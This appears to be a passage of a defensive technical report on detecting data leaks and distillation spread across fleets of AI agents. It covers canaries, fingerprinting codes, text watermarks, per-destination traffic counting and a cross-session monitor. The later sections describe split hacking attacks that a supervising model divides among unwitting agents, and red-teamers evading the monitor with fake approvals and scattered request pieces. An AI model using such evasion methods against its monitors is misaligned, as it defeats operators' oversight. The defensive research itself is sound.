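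The operator can also use *keyed hashes*, which mix a secret key into every hash so that someone who steals only the index can't test guesses against it. However, the monitor needs the key to hash the traffic, so an intruder who takes over the monitor gets both the key and the index. To limit the damage, each department could use its own key and report only the ID numbers of the passages it has seen leaving. The fleet monitor can calculate the combined coverage from those numbers without holding an index.

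The operator can also store fewer fingerprints. Shu and Yao detected almost as many leaking packets using only 10% of them. A random tenth is also enough to estimate combined coverage. In the example, the operator could estimate the 63% to within about 1.5 percentage points from 1,000 stored passages. However, a leak of a single passage would go unnoticed nine times in ten.

### Giving each instance its own bait

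Matching can show that a document is leaving the company, but someone who finds it outside can't tell which instance it came from. If each instance had a different copy, the leaked copy could identify the source.

The simplest way to make copies differ is to plant a *canary*, a fake secret with no legitimate use, such as a password for an account that nobody needs. The operator gives each instance a different canary and records which instance received it. If anyone tries to log in with that password, the operator knows that it leaked and which instance it leaked from. Unlike the real credentials that linked OpenAI's investigation with Hugging Face's, a canary triggers an alert by itself the first time anyone uses it.

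The alarm needs no baseline or statistics, and it works even if the thief encrypted the data on the way out. But the canary has to be in the part that leaks. In the example, each agent sends 10 of its 10,000 passages, so an agent with one canary has a 0.1% chance of sending it. Across 1,000 agents, the chance that at least one canary gets out is 63%. With ten canaries in each copy, that chance rises to 99.996%.

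A canary also works only if someone uses it or a monitor recognises it in outgoing traffic. A thief who only wants to read the source code may never try the passwords in it, and a summary of the code may leave them out. False alarms are rare but possible. For example, an agent might find the password while fixing a configuration file and test whether it works. The operator then has to check whether the login came from the agent's own sandbox or from outside.

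### Marking the copies themselves

The operator can vary harmless details of the real document instead of adding a fake secret, such as the order of a list or the choice between two synonyms. Each choice can carry one binary digit. Fourteen choices are enough to give 10,000 instances different marks, because 2 to the power of 14 is 16,384.

These short marks fail when someone combines copies. Suppose four instances have the marks 00, 01, 10 and 11. Anyone who has the copies marked 01 and 10 can see that they differ in both places, and can produce a document marked 00 or 11, which points to an innocent instance.

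*Collusion-resistant codes* are sets of longer marks that still identify at least one real source after such mixing. They rely on the marking assumption. As *The Blob* (2020) explains, colluders can't detect a mark where all their copies contain the same symbol, so that symbol survives in the leaked version. They can choose the symbol only where their copies differ.

*Robust Fingerprint of Location Trajectories Under Differential Privacy* (2022) gives a small example of the first well-known code, by Dan Boneh and James Shaw. Four users receive nine digits each, in three blocks of three:

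| User | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 111 | 111 | 111 |
| 2 | 000 | 111 | 111 |
| 3 | 000 | 000 | 111 |
| 4 | 000 | 000 | 000 |

The owner scatters the nine positions through the document in a secret order. User 3 is the only one whose digits differ between blocks 2 and 3. If users 2 and 4 compare their copies, they find six positions that differ, but they can't tell which belong to block 2 and which to block 3. With long enough blocks, any mixture they make will contain about the same share of 1s in both, so nothing points to user 3. The share of 1s jumps between blocks 1 and 2, which points to user 2. Three-digit blocks are too short for this to be reliable, because chance alone can create a jump.

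Reliable blocks make the code very long. According to *PSUM* (2017), its length grows with the fourth power of the number of colluders. In 2003 Gábor Tardos found a random code that grows only with the square. To make sure that c colluders have at most a probability ε of getting any particular innocent user accused, it needs about

100 · c² · ln(1/ε)

marks. For each position, Tardos's method picks at random how common the digit 1 will be among the users. The owner later gives each user a score for agreeing with the leaked copy, and agreement on a rare digit counts for more.

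The square comes from the same arithmetic as the square-root law. Each of the c colluders supplies about 1/c of the leaked marks, so each mark raises a colluder's expected score in proportion to 1/c. Over m marks, the expected score rises in proportion to m/c, while chance differences between innocent users' scores grow only with √m. If there are ten times as many colluders, the owner needs a hundred times as many marks for them to stand out as clearly.

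Later work shortened the code. Škorić, Vladimirova and colleagues, in *Tardos fingerprinting is better than we thought*, showed that about a fifth of Tardos's length is enough for typical error rates. Nuida, Hagiwara and colleagues, in *Optimization of Memory Usage in Tardos's Fingerprinting Codes*, reduced it to 20.6%. *The Blob* quotes a sufficient length that works out at about a twentieth of Tardos's. The table uses ε = 10⁻⁶, which for 10,000 instances means about a 1% chance of accusing at least one innocent instance.

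| Code | Marks needed for 20 colluders | Marks needed for 1,000 colluders |
|---|---|---|
| Tardos's original | 553,000 | 1.4 billion |
| About a fifth of that length | 110,000 | 280 million |
| Length quoted in *The Blob* | 27,000 | 68 million |

A 100 MB repository with one harmless variation in every kilobyte can hold 100,000 marks. For 20 colluders, that is enough for the shortest code but not for the original. For 1,000 colluders, the original code needs more marks than the repository has bits, and even the shortest would need a mark every 1.5 bytes.

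Missing passages make this worse. *The Blob* gives a formula for how long the code must be when colluders delete some of the marks they can't detect. If leaking only 63% of the document has the same effect as deleting the other marks, the code has to be about two and a half times longer.

#### If nobody compares the copies

However, these codes guard against colluders who compare several copies of the same passage. In a split leak, the instances may send different passages. The operator can then repeat an instance's 14-digit mark in every passage and trace each leaked passage to its source. When 1,000 agents each send 10 random passages, about 58% of the passages that get out come from only one agent, so the thief has no second copy to compare. Against this kind of leak, a short mark repeated often is more useful than a long code spread over the whole document.

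Both kinds of marking create practical problems for a fleet. Agents that work on the same repository need consistent copies of it, and a formatting tool may remove the variations whenever someone saves a file. The operator also has to record which session received which copy, and keep that record for as long as a leak might take to surface. Paraphrasing removes the marks, as it removes fingerprints, but they survive encryption because they are still in the copy when the thief decrypts it.

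### Watermarks that survive training

In a distillation campaign, no single reply is secret, and the loss comes from the whole collection. If all the replies carry the same watermark, spreading the requests over more accounts doesn't weaken it, because the rival trains on all the replies together.

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and normally uses a random number to choose among the plausible ones. A keyed watermark replaces that random number with one calculated from a secret key and the preceding few tokens. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes a common version. It gives each candidate token such a number, R, between 0 and 1, and picks the token with the highest value of R^(1/p), where p is the probability the model gave that token. Averaged over all possible keys, each token is chosen as often as before, so the quality doesn't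 suffer. But the chosen tokens tend to have high values of R, which anyone with the key can check by adding up −ln(1 − R) over the text.

In text without the watermark, each token adds 1 to the score on average, with a standard deviation of 1. The watermark adds at least 0.64 times the token's *entropy*, a measure of how uncertain the model was about the choice. With an average entropy of 0.5, a 400-token text scores at least 6.4 standard deviations above the average for text without the watermark. If the entropy is 0.05, as it might be in computer code with few free choices, that minimum falls to 0.6, and the tester needs a hundred times as much text for an equally clear result.

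In August 2026, Anthropic announced a watermark of this family for future Claude models (*How Claude's text watermark works*, 2026). The watermark carries no information about the user or organisation, so it can't show which account a text came from. Anthropic acknowledges that the watermark is sparse in code and factual passages, hard to detect in short samples, and lost if someone rewrites the text completely. It can't help trace the distillation campaigns that Anthropic had counted up to July, because they took place before the announcement.

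#### From marked text to a marked model

*Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024), by Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, showed that a model trained on watermarked text reproduces traces of the watermark in its own writing. They found that without a watermark, it was difficult in realistic conditions to tell whether a model had learned from another model's text. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025), a thesis that includes this work, reports p-values below 10⁻⁵ when only 5% of the training text was watermarked. *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (2025) cites p-values below 10⁻³⁰ even when the tester's questions differed from the training data.

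Newer tests under harder conditions are less encouraging. Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026), in *Watermark Basins*, trained 1,200 small models of 24 types on watermarked solutions to maths problems, then tried to detect this training from the models' answers alone. The older test counts the tokens that the watermark's key favours. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it detected 29% of the models when the watermark depended on one preceding token, and 1.3% when it depended on three.

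Their own test caught 79% and 45%. It first runs about 1,900 questions through the suspect model, which produces roughly a million tokens of answers. It then calculates how the weights of a small, clean model would have to change to make those answers more likely. It does the same for text that the original model writes with the real key and with each of 999 decoy keys. After removing the kinds of change that clean models have in common, it ranks the 1,000 keys by how closely their changes resemble the suspect's. If the suspect never learned from watermarked text, the real key has a one in 1,000 chance of coming first.

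The test has to cover the skill that was copied. When models were trained on maths solutions, the watermark could be detected in their answers to similar maths questions, but detection was close to chance on programming and general conversation. A company that doesn't know which skill its rival copied would have to test many, and each further test adds another chance of a false alarm.

The share of watermarked text also matters. When the watermark depended on three preceding tokens, the test did no better than chance if 10% or less of the training text was watermarked, and caught over 90% of models once the share reached 75%, at a false-positive rate of 1%. A rival that trains on the output of several companies' models may therefore escape detection by each company's test. The thesis's figure of 5% came from different watermarks, models and tests, so it does not guarantee detection when the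 training set is diluted.

#### Further training and other kinds of mark

*On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) found that models can lose a learned watermark when they continue training on normal text. Chang and colleagues' test also did no better than chance after the models were trained further on clean examples of general reasoning. Nearly all the models remained detectable after training by trial and error with rewards, which developers commonly use to improve reasoning, and after mild compression. Rewriting the solutions before training on them weakened the signal.

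The trace remained in the weights after the clean training. A tester with the weights and the original training text could identify 82% to 97% of those models at a false-positive rate of 1%. Chang and colleagues treat this as an idealised case, because a tester normally has neither. In a distillation campaign, though, the provider may have kept the replies it sent to the suspected accounts, and some rivals publish their models' weights. By linking the accounts, the provider could then gather the text needed for the stronger test.

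Other researchers are trying to make watermarks easier for a model to inherit. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) compares a watermark of this kind with an older type that favours a secret list of tokens, and finds that the new one better balances text quality against the strength of the trace. *Radioactive Feedback* (2026) covers rivals who use the stronger model only to score their own model's answers. Those scores can pass on a detectable preference for certain forms of answer and ways of solving a problem, although deliberate attempts to remove the preference weaken it.

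*Steal the Knowledge, Inherit the Mark* (2026) hides a message of several bits instead of a yes or no, and can detect it even when some of the bits are wrong. The message comes from the owner's key and identifies the owner. If a provider gave every account its own message, training on the outputs of 24,000 accounts would blend 24,000 messages, which is the same collusion problem on a much larger scale.

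A positive test also does not establish how the text reached the rival. The developer may have run the accounts, bought saved conversations from a reseller, or collected text that Claude's users had published. The provider needs evidence about the accounts to tell these apart.

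## Can traffic be joined by destination, timing and account?

The pieces of a divided secret are of little use until someone combines them, so they usually have to end up in one place, such as a server or a storage account. An operator that adds up traffic by receiver instead of by sender can therefore see the pieces as one transfer, even if they are encrypted.

The leak of 10 KB from each of 10,000 coding agents raises each agent's uploads by a fiftieth of a standard deviation and the fleet's total by two standard deviations. If all the data goes to one web domain that the fleet has never used before, that domain's daily total rises from zero to 100 MB. The fleet's ordinary uploads go to other domains, so they add no noise to this one.

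### Counting what each domain receives

Researchers have tested this idea on stolen data hidden in DNS lookups. A thief registers a domain, and malware looks up names that put stolen data in front of that domain. DNS passes each lookup to the thief's server, whichever computer sent it.

*Information-Based Heavy Hitters for Real-Time DNS Data Exfiltration Detection and Prevention* (Ozery, Nadler and Shabtai, 2023) describes a detector that estimates how much information each domain has received. A *heavy hitter* is an item that accounts for a large share of a data stream. The detector splits each queried name into a domain and the subdomain in front of it, then counts the subdomain's characters as information. It counts each subdomain only once, so a million lookups of the same web address add almost nothing.

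Storing every subdomain would take too much memory, so the detector uses HyperLogLog to estimate the number of different items. It turns each item into a random-looking binary number. About one in 2^l of these numbers starts with l zeros, so if the longest run of leading zeros so far is l, there have probably been about 2^l different items. HyperLogLog combines many such estimates to reduce the error. To count characters instead of subdomains, the detector enters a 20-character subdomain as 20 different items.

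The detector keeps these estimates for a fixed number of domains, typically 1,000. It gives each combination of domain and subdomain a random-looking value between 0 and 1, and stores the lowest value for each domain. On average, the lowest value is 0.5 for a domain with one subdomain and about 0.01 for a domain with 99. When the list is full, the detector drops the domain with the highest stored value, which has probably received little data. It raises an alert when a domain's estimate passes a limit, and clears the list every two minutes so that domains appearing later have a fair chance of being included.

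The detector doesn't use the sender's identity, so splitting a leak over more computers doesn't help the thief. With a limit of 0.7 bytes per second per domain, a thief with one domain can collect about 60 KB a day without an alert, no matter how many instances send it. If the same limit applied to each of 10,000 instances separately, the thief could collect about 600 MB a day.

Ozery and colleagues tested the detector on 5 billion real queries from about 130,000 computers. They added artificial leaks that imitated three known tools to 1,300 of the computers. They also adjusted the detector's limit to give different false-positive rates on earlier traffic.

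| False-positive rate allowed in training | Limit per domain, bytes per second | Leaking computers caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.7 | 100% |
| 0.1% | 5 | 100% |
| 0.01% | 65 | 98–100% |
| 0.001% | 275 | 92–100% |

At the lowest limit, the detector also flagged about 430 clean computers over six days. Each leaking computer in the test had its own domain, so the test did not measure how well the detector catches many computers sending data to one domain. The design suggests it should catch them at least as easily, because their data would add up.

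On a further 255 billion queries from 753 organisations, with a limit of 6 bytes per second, the detector raised 17 alerts in 13 days. Manual inspection found that 15 were false. The other two were real hidden channels, one from a security company's simulated theft and one from a VPN service that sends its traffic through DNS.

To keep false alarms this low, the researchers ignored a million popular domains and any domain the detector flagged during a trial period. They recommend a trial of at least an hour and assume hardly any leaks occur during it. If a leak is already running, the operator will list its domain as harmless, and the detector will ignore it from then on.

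### Shared services and scattered receivers

Monitoring that ignores popular domains can miss a thief who collects data at a service the fleet uses every day, as in the Nx attack, where the stolen secrets went to GitHub. If each coding agent's daily uploads to such a site have a standard deviation of 0.4 MB, the fleet's daily total for that site has a standard deviation of 40 MB. The 100 MB leak then raises the site's total by 2.5 standard deviations, which is hardly better than the 2 standard deviations by which it raises the fleet's overall total.

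The operator can get a clearer signal by counting uploads to each account, repository or storage folder within the service. A network log usually shows only an encrypted connection to the service, so the operator has to get these details from the agents' tool calls. Counting this way would still have failed against the Nx attack, because it uploaded each victim's secrets to the victim's own account.

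Content-delivery networks, which serve many companies' websites from the same addresses, can hide even the name of the service. In *Detecting Shadow AI*, Canale and Soulis (2026) tested a detector for unapproved AI agents on a Windows computer. For connections through such a network, the detector could identify the service only while the DNS lookup remained in the computer's cache, which was one to five minutes. An hourly check of open connections would miss many names, so the operator should record the name when the connection opens.

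A thief can also spread the data over many receivers. The table divides the same 100 MB equally.

| Receivers | Senders per receiver | Data per receiver |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 100 MB |
| 100 | 100 | 1 MB |
| 10,000 | 1 | 10 KB |

If each sender has its own receiver, counting by receiver is no better than counting by sender. But 10,000 domains that the fleet has never contacted would be unusual in themselves, so the operator should also track how many new destinations appear each day. This wouldn't help if all the receivers were accounts on the same popular service.

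When the leaked data is a provider's own replies, the receivers are customer accounts. The distillation campaigns against Claude used thousands of accounts and combined the replies elsewhere, so Anthropic had to link the accounts by other evidence, such as shared payment methods and synchronised timing.

### Linking senders by what they do

Two older studies show how a defender can connect senders without a shared receiver. In *Detecting Stealthy, Distributed SSH Brute-Forcing*, Javed and Paxson looked for attackers who spread password guesses across many computers so that each makes only a few. They used login records from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory from 2005 to 2012.

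Their detector first looks for a change across the whole laboratory by dividing all password logins into batches of 100 and counting the failures in each. Normally about 7 in 100 failed, with a standard deviation of 4.24, compared with the 2.55 expected if each attempt had failed independently. The difference corresponds to a correlation of about 0.018 between attempts in the same batch, slightly more than the 0.01 that ruined the pooled signal in the earlier fleet example. Attempts are correlated because people who forget a password fail several times in a row, and some people make more mistakes than others.

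Javed and Paxson built this extra variation into their model of normal failures. They then used a cumulative sum, the running score of evidence described earlier, to look for a rise of 10 failures per batch. Such a rise would typically trigger an alarm after five batches, or about a day.

The researchers tried to identify which computers had taken part only after an alarm. They set aside users who had previously logged in from the same computer, then searched by hand for what they call "coordination glue", such as many computers trying the same set of servers or the same username.

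The detector flagged 99 periods, of which 9 were false alarms. The other 90 belonged to 35 campaigns involving 9,306 attacking computers, and the detector wrongly flagged only 37 harmless ones. In one campaign, 1,734 computers each made fewer than six attempts an hour. Two campaigns succeeded in breaking in, and the laboratory had apparently never noticed one of them. But Javed and Paxson say a detector that monitored each outside computer's traffic to the whole laboratory could have caught many of the campaigns. They name three that it would have missed.

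This approach suits password guessing because most guesses fail, and failures are fairly rare in normal use. A data leak may consist entirely of successful uploads, so a fleet operator would need to look for another event that is rare in normal use, such as a first visit to a new destination or a refused request for a file.

Attackers' software may also leave a common trace. *Fingerprinting Tooling used for SSH Compromisation Attempts* proposes linking password guessers by the program they use, because running the same program everywhere is simpler and cheaper for attackers. The fixed prompt in Alibaba's requests to Claude was a similar clue.

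#### Grouping computers that behave alike

A *botnet* is a group of infected computers that one person controls. In *BotMiner* (2008), Gu, Perdisci and colleagues looked for botnets by grouping computers that behave alike, even when they contact different servers.

BotMiner combines all of a computer's connections to the same destination in a day and describes them by connections per hour, packets per connection, bytes per packet and bytes per second. It groups computers with similar communication patterns, and separately groups computers that show the same suspicious activity, such as scanning for weaknesses or sending spam. A computer becomes a suspect if it shares both a communication pattern and a suspicious activity with others, or if it appears in groups for two different suspicious activities.

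The researchers added recordings of eight botnets, one at a time, to a day's traffic from a university network. BotMiner found all eight, including two in which the infected computers communicated directly with each other instead of through a central server. It identified every member of six botnets and missed one computer in each of the other two. But some recordings didn't contain the botnets' scanning or spam, and for these the researchers assumed that BotMiner would have detected that activity. Over ten days of traffic without the botnets, BotMiner wrongly flagged zero to nine computers a day, at most about 1% of those active.

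Similar traffic is weaker evidence in an AI fleet than it was on the university network. People use computers in different ways, so a group with nearly identical traffic is suspicious. Thousands of copies of one agent will have similar traffic because they run the same software on similar tasks. A fleet operator would have to rely more on the second kind of evidence, or first remove the patterns common to all instances.

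Canale and Soulis found a related weakness in judging software by behaviour alone. Some of the harmless programs in their test were "behavioural twins" of AI agents, meaning the same program connected to a service that wasn't an AI model. Two simple rules based on behaviour flagged every twin. Their own detector, which also checked which service the program contacted, flagged none. The test used only 12 artificial agents on one computer, but it supports recording the destination's identity as well as the traffic pattern.

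#### When shared timing is a coincidence

If each of 10,000 instances sends 100 messages a day at random times, the fleet sends about 12 messages every second. Two instances that send in the same second are therefore probably unrelated.

Repeated coincidences are stronger evidence. Two unrelated instances would coincide about 0.12 times a day on average, but the fleet contains about 50 million pairs, so some 340 of them would reach four coincidences by chance every day. If the operator requires six in a day, only about one pair a week would reach the threshold by chance.

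Jobs that start on the hour and retries after a network failure would link thousands of innocent instances by timing, so the operator has to remove the effects of schedules and outages before counting. Shared timing is stronger evidence when the pattern is irregular. In one campaign that Javed and Paxson studied, guesses against the laboratory and against decoy servers in Norway sped up, slowed down and stopped in nearly the same pattern, with a delay between the two.

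### What the logs must record

All of these methods depend on details the operator has to record in advance. Every instance needs its own identity, because a shared login like the one at OpenAI makes all its users look like one sender. When an agent starts other agents, the log should record which started which. Otherwise, a task that one agent divides among 50 helpers looks like 50 separate jobs.

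The machines' clocks also have to be synchronized. If one clock is a minute fast, the combined log may show one instance reading a file after another instance sent out the file's contents.

The operator also has to keep the records for longer than a leak might last. Stealing 1 TB of weights at half a megabyte a day from each of 10,000 instances takes 200 days, so an operator that deletes records after 90 days never has more than 45% of the evidence at once. The records need not take up much space. Gu and colleagues stored a day of their university network's connection records, without contents, in 200 MB to 1 GB. At the higher figure, a year of records takes 365 GB.

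OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises how software reports its activity, is developing common field names for AI agents. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines the fields used to record creating and running agents. A *span* is the record of one operation, such as a call to an agent, and can include a reference to the operation that started it.

| What a fleet monitor needs | What the agent conventions offer |
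|---|---|
| Identity of each instance | An agent ID, required only where applicable |
| Identity of each session | A conversation ID, required when available |
| Links between agents | References from one span to another |
| Destination of outgoing data | The address of the AI model's server |
| Amount of outgoing data | Tokens sent to and from the model |

The agent ID identifies "the GenAI agent", but the definition doesn't specify whether two running copies of the same agent should have different IDs. If the copies share an ID, the operator has to add an instance ID.

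The address and the token counts describe the agent's exchanges with its model. An agent can upload a 5 GB file with a two-line command that barely changes the token count. The operator therefore has to join the agent's spans to network records, which show the destination and number of bytes, using an identifier that appears in both.

The field names may still change, because OpenTelemetry moved the AI conventions into a separate project in June 2026 and that project had made no official release by 21 August (Wang, 2026). A developer's proposal for the website software Drupal, *Standardize thread/caller correlation on AI OTel spans*, shows what happens without a shared standard. Drupal's AI software used its own labels to connect agents with their helpers, so every tool that displayed the logs had to reconstruct the connections itself. When the developers added a new label, none of the existing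 tools read it.

Unapproved agents may not appear in these logs. An operator can scan employees' computers for them, but in Canale and Soulis's test, only about one scan in three detected an intermittently active agent.

### What sampling loses

Companies often save money by keeping detailed records for only a sample of their traffic. This weakens pooling because the signal grows with the square root of the number of instances. In the earlier 5 GB example, the total from 10,000 instances shifts by ten standard deviations. The shift falls to 3.2 standard deviations if the operator keeps records for a random 10% of instances, and to one if it keeps 1%.

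An operator could instead record 1% of the messages from every instance. Suppose the fleet sends a million messages a day of about 200 KB each, or 200 GB in total. The operator estimates that total by multiplying the recorded amount by 100, but chance variation in how many messages are sampled adds an error of about 2 GB. The 5 GB leak then equals about 2.4 standard deviations of the estimate.

Message sampling does less harm to a count of how many instances contact each destination. If 10,000 instances each send one message to the same unfamiliar domain and 1% of messages are kept, the records will show about 100 different instances contacting it, which is enough to raise suspicion. But if one instance sends a stolen encryption key in a single message, there is a 99% chance that the message will not be in the records.

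### Keeping totals in less memory

An operator can avoid much of this loss by keeping totals for all traffic and detailed records for only some of it. Keeping a total for every destination can still take a lot of space. The queries that Ozery and colleagues collected over eight days in 2021 and 2022 went to 43 million different domains.

A *count-min sketch* stores approximate totals in a small table of counters. The table might have ten rows of 27,200 counters. Each row has its own hash function, which assigns every destination to one counter in that row. When an instance sends 10 KB to a destination, the sketch adds 10 KB to that destination's counter in every row. Other destinations share these counters, so a counter may be higher than a destination's true total but never lower. The operator uses the lowest of the destination's ten counters as the estimate.

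With w counters in each of d rows, the estimate exceeds the true total by more than e/w of all traffic with a probability of at most e^(−d), where e is about 2.718. This table takes about 2.2 MB of memory at 8 bytes per counter. For the coding fleet's 20 GB a day, its estimate is too high by more than 2 MB at most about one time in 22,000. A 100 MB leak to one domain would therefore stand out, but if the thief split it across 10,000 domains, the 10 KB sent to each would be too small to distinguish from the error.

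Sketches are also easy to combine. If every office uses the same hash functions, the operator can add the tables counter by counter and get the same result as one table for the whole fleet. But the table doesn't store destination names, so the operator has to know which destinations to look up, usually by keeping a separate list of those with high estimates. The table also doesn't record who sent the data.

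HyperLogLog can fill part of that gap by estimating how many different instances contacted each destination. A thousand instances contacting an obscure domain for the first time would be suspicious even if each sent very little data.

### Can an operator pool records without watching each user?

A log that links accounts, destinations and times can reveal a lot about people who have done nothing wrong. It might show which employee's agent contacted a cancer clinic, or which customer's agent sent files to a journalist. Staff could misuse the log, and a thief could use it to see who the company's customers are and where their agents connect. Keeping the log for longer helps detect slow leaks but makes both risks worse.

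Pooled detection does not always need individual records. The test on the fleet's total uses one number a day, and the operator can add random noise to that number to protect individuals. *Differential privacy* is a way to choose how much noise to add so that the published number would be almost as likely without any one person's data.

Suppose the operator in the 5 GB example counts at most 40 MB a day from each instance, which is twice the average. At a common privacy setting, the presence or absence of one instance changes the probability of any published result by at most a factor of e. Meeting that limit requires adding noise with a standard deviation of about 57 MB. The total already varies by 500 MB, so the noise reduces the signal only from 10 standard deviations to 9.9.

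However, this protects only one instance for one day. If a customer runs 100 instances, hiding that customer's activity takes 100 times as much noise, and the signal falls below one standard deviation. Each daily total also reveals a little more, so applying the same limit to a month of totals takes 30 times as much noise as for one day. For single instances, that cuts each day's signal to 2.8 standard deviations, although adding up the 30 days brings it back to about 15.

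*Secure aggregation* hides the individual figures without changing the total. Two departments agree on a large random number. One adds it to its figure and the other subtracts it, so the collector learns neither figure but gets the correct sum. With more departments, every pair does the same. The ten-sigma signal is unchanged. The exact total may still reveal something about a small group, so an operator may want to add noise as well.

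The same technique can count the instances above each cut-off, and higher criticism needs only those counts. In either case, the figures should come from network equipment that the agents don't control, because a compromised instance could report a false figure and nobody could inspect it.

Destination totals need more care, because the name of a rarely visited site can be revealing. The operator could release a site's name only when a noisy count of the users who contacted it is high. This rule suits detecting split leaks, in which many senders share a receiver, and it hides sites that only one person visits, but it would also hide a leak from a single account.

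An alarm based on totals does little to identify who is responsible, so investigators need individual records. The operator could encrypt these records, keep them for a limited time, and require a second team's approval to open them after an alarm. That reduces routine surveillance, but innocent users' records still exist and someone can read them.

### What sharing between companies adds

A thief may spread a leak across several companies' agents, so that each company sees only part of it. If ten similar companies pooled their totals, and their normal traffic varied independently, a leak spread evenly across them would have a signal-to-noise ratio √10 (about 3.2) times higher than at any one company. If only one company were leaking, pooling would add noise from the other nine and lower the ratio by the same factor.

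Ozery and colleagues compared a single detector for the DNS traffic of all 753 organisations with a separate detector in each organisation. Both raised almost the same number of false alarms, so the researchers concluded that organisations don't need to pool their data. The comparison did not include a leak split across organisations, where combining the counts would help most.

Lists of suspicious senders and receivers are easier to share than traffic totals. OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their investigations by finding the same storage account and credentials in both. If companies shared these lists earlier, they could use each other's discoveries to protect themselves, but false entries would spread too. Hashing the names on a list gives little privacy, because domain names are easy to guess.

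Javed and Paxson's results give some idea of how often another organisation's records would contain a match. They compared the laboratory's attackers with records from four other sites, and 16 of the 35 campaigns appeared at one or more of those sites. In those 16 campaigns, on average about 70% of the attacking computers appeared at more than one site. But the other sites had no record of one campaign, which used 88 computers to try six usernames, all valid at the laboratory.

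## Can a monitor that reads across sessions see what no single session shows?

Matching sessions by destination or account works only if they share one. In the earlier example of credentials leaking over four sessions, only the last session contacts anyone outside, and each could run under a different account. The remaining link is their subject matter, which a monitor can find only by reading the sessions.

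A monitor can't read all of a large fleet's transcripts at once. If each of 10,000 instances produces 20,000 tokens of transcript a day, the fleet produces 200 million. A model that can take in a million tokens at a time would need 200 separate readings, and the four sessions would probably end up in different ones. So the operator first has to decide which transcripts a model should read together.

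### Grouping requests as they arrive

Brown and colleagues built a monitor that makes this choice as requests come in. Each request consists of the user's latest message and the rest of the agent's context.

First, a small language model scores how suspicious the request is on its own, from 0 to 1. A standard monitor does only this.

The new monitor then computes an *embedding* of the request, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It compares this embedding with the average embedding of each existing group of requests, whichever accounts they came from. It then adds the request to the closest group, or starts a new group if none is close enough.

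Each group has a list of its most suspicious requests, without duplicates. The monitor adds up the highest scores on the list. It calls a second language model if the sum passes a limit and enough individual scores are above a minimum, or if a single request looks very suspicious. The second model reads the current request alongside the group's most suspicious earlier ones, then allows or refuses the current request. It is instructed to give more weight to evidence from several sessions than to repetition within one.

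As an invented example, suppose the standard monitor refuses any request that scores above 0.8, and the new one also reviews a group of requests when its top five scores add up to more than 2.5. Five requests from five accounts, each scoring 0.55, would all pass the standard monitor, but their scores add up to 2.75, so the second model would review them together.

The monitor stays fast because it compares each new request with groups of earlier transcripts instead of with every transcript. With 100,000 earlier transcripts in 1,000 groups, a new request needs 1,000 comparisons. Regrouping all the transcripts by comparing every pair would take about 5 billion.

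### How well it caught split attacks

The researchers tested the monitor on hacking exercises. A supervising model divided each exercise into narrow jobs, described them as ordinary engineering work, and gave them to agents that weren't told the overall aim. The researchers mixed the agents' conversations with recordings of harmless coding and web-browsing agents. They ran 50 attacks and repeated the test five times with different harmless traffic.

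An attack counted as caught if the monitor refused any of its requests, and a harmless conversation counted as a false positive if the monitor refused anything in it.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Cross-session | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Cross-session | 65.8% | 1.47% |
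| 100 | Standard | 85% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Cross-session | 85.0% | 4.30% |

Recall fell from over 80% to 66% with more harmless traffic, partly because the false-positive rate was stricter. Comparing settings with similar recall is fairer. To catch about 85% of attacks, the cross-session monitor disturbed roughly 3% of harmless conversations in the lighter traffic and 4.3% in the heavier traffic, while the standard monitor disturbed 9%. Even in the heavier traffic, reading across sessions roughly halved the share of harmless conversations disturbed.

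A group's list of suspicious requests probably works less well in heavy traffic because harmless requests crowd out the attack. Suppose an attack puts 20 requests into a group, each scoring 0.6, and one harmless request in 200 scores higher. About one harmless request outranks the attack if the group contains 200 harmless requests, and about ten do if it contains 2,000. If the second model receives only the top ten along with the current request, the current request is then the only part of the attack it receives.

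Real attacks are probably much rarer than one conversation in a hundred. At the lowest false-positive rate in the table, 1.47%, a fleet with 10,000 conversations a day would interrupt about 147 harmless ones daily, even if no one was attacking it.

The monitor also caught attacks earlier. In the heavier traffic, its 99th-percentile detection delay was 25.4 harmful steps, compared with 37.2 for the standard monitor. It took hardly any longer than the standard monitor on about 99% of requests, but the rest had to wait for the second model.

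#### Two months of attacks on the monitor

Six people then spent two months trying to defeat the monitor, with full access to its suspicion scores and groups. They made more than 100,000 attempts under 1,159 user IDs. They found that the pieces of one attack could land in neighbouring groups, leaving no group that contained enough evidence, so the researchers began matching each request with several related groups instead of one. The testers also found that ambiguous requests stayed in a group's memory for too long and caused false alarms, so the researchers changed how the monitor selects its evidence.

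What users write can also mislead a monitor that reads it. The testers planted text meant to deceive the monitor, such as fake approvals, in 644 sessions, and the monitor caught 528 of those sessions (82%).

The monitor was also useful against ordinary attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules. People who try this often reuse variations of the same trick, even when they switch accounts. The monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related material built up across sessions, but a longer history within one conversation stopped helping after the first few thousand tokens.

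Brown and colleagues acknowledge that someone who puts enough effort into disguising the pieces can still complete part of a task. All their attacks were hacking exercises, and the judge was a small model from April 2025.

### What should the monitor remember?

The group's list of suspicious requests is a form of selective memory, which some of the same researchers had tried on single users in an earlier study. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) looked at users who break a dangerous biology or hacking question into innocent-looking parts. A monitor that keeps only a user's latest prompts loses the early parts once enough harmless prompts have followed. Their monitor kept the 30 most suspicious prompts out of as many as 400, regardless of when they were written.

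The detection score is the probability that the monitor rates a random harmful case as more suspicious than a random harmless one, so 0.5 means guessing. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, the score rose from 0.71 for single prompts to 0.86 for users tracked with a 30-prompt memory. A smaller judge improved only from 0.76 to 0.79. Mixing in harmless prompts still raised false alarms considerably, and the method needs all of a user's prompts to be traceable to one account.

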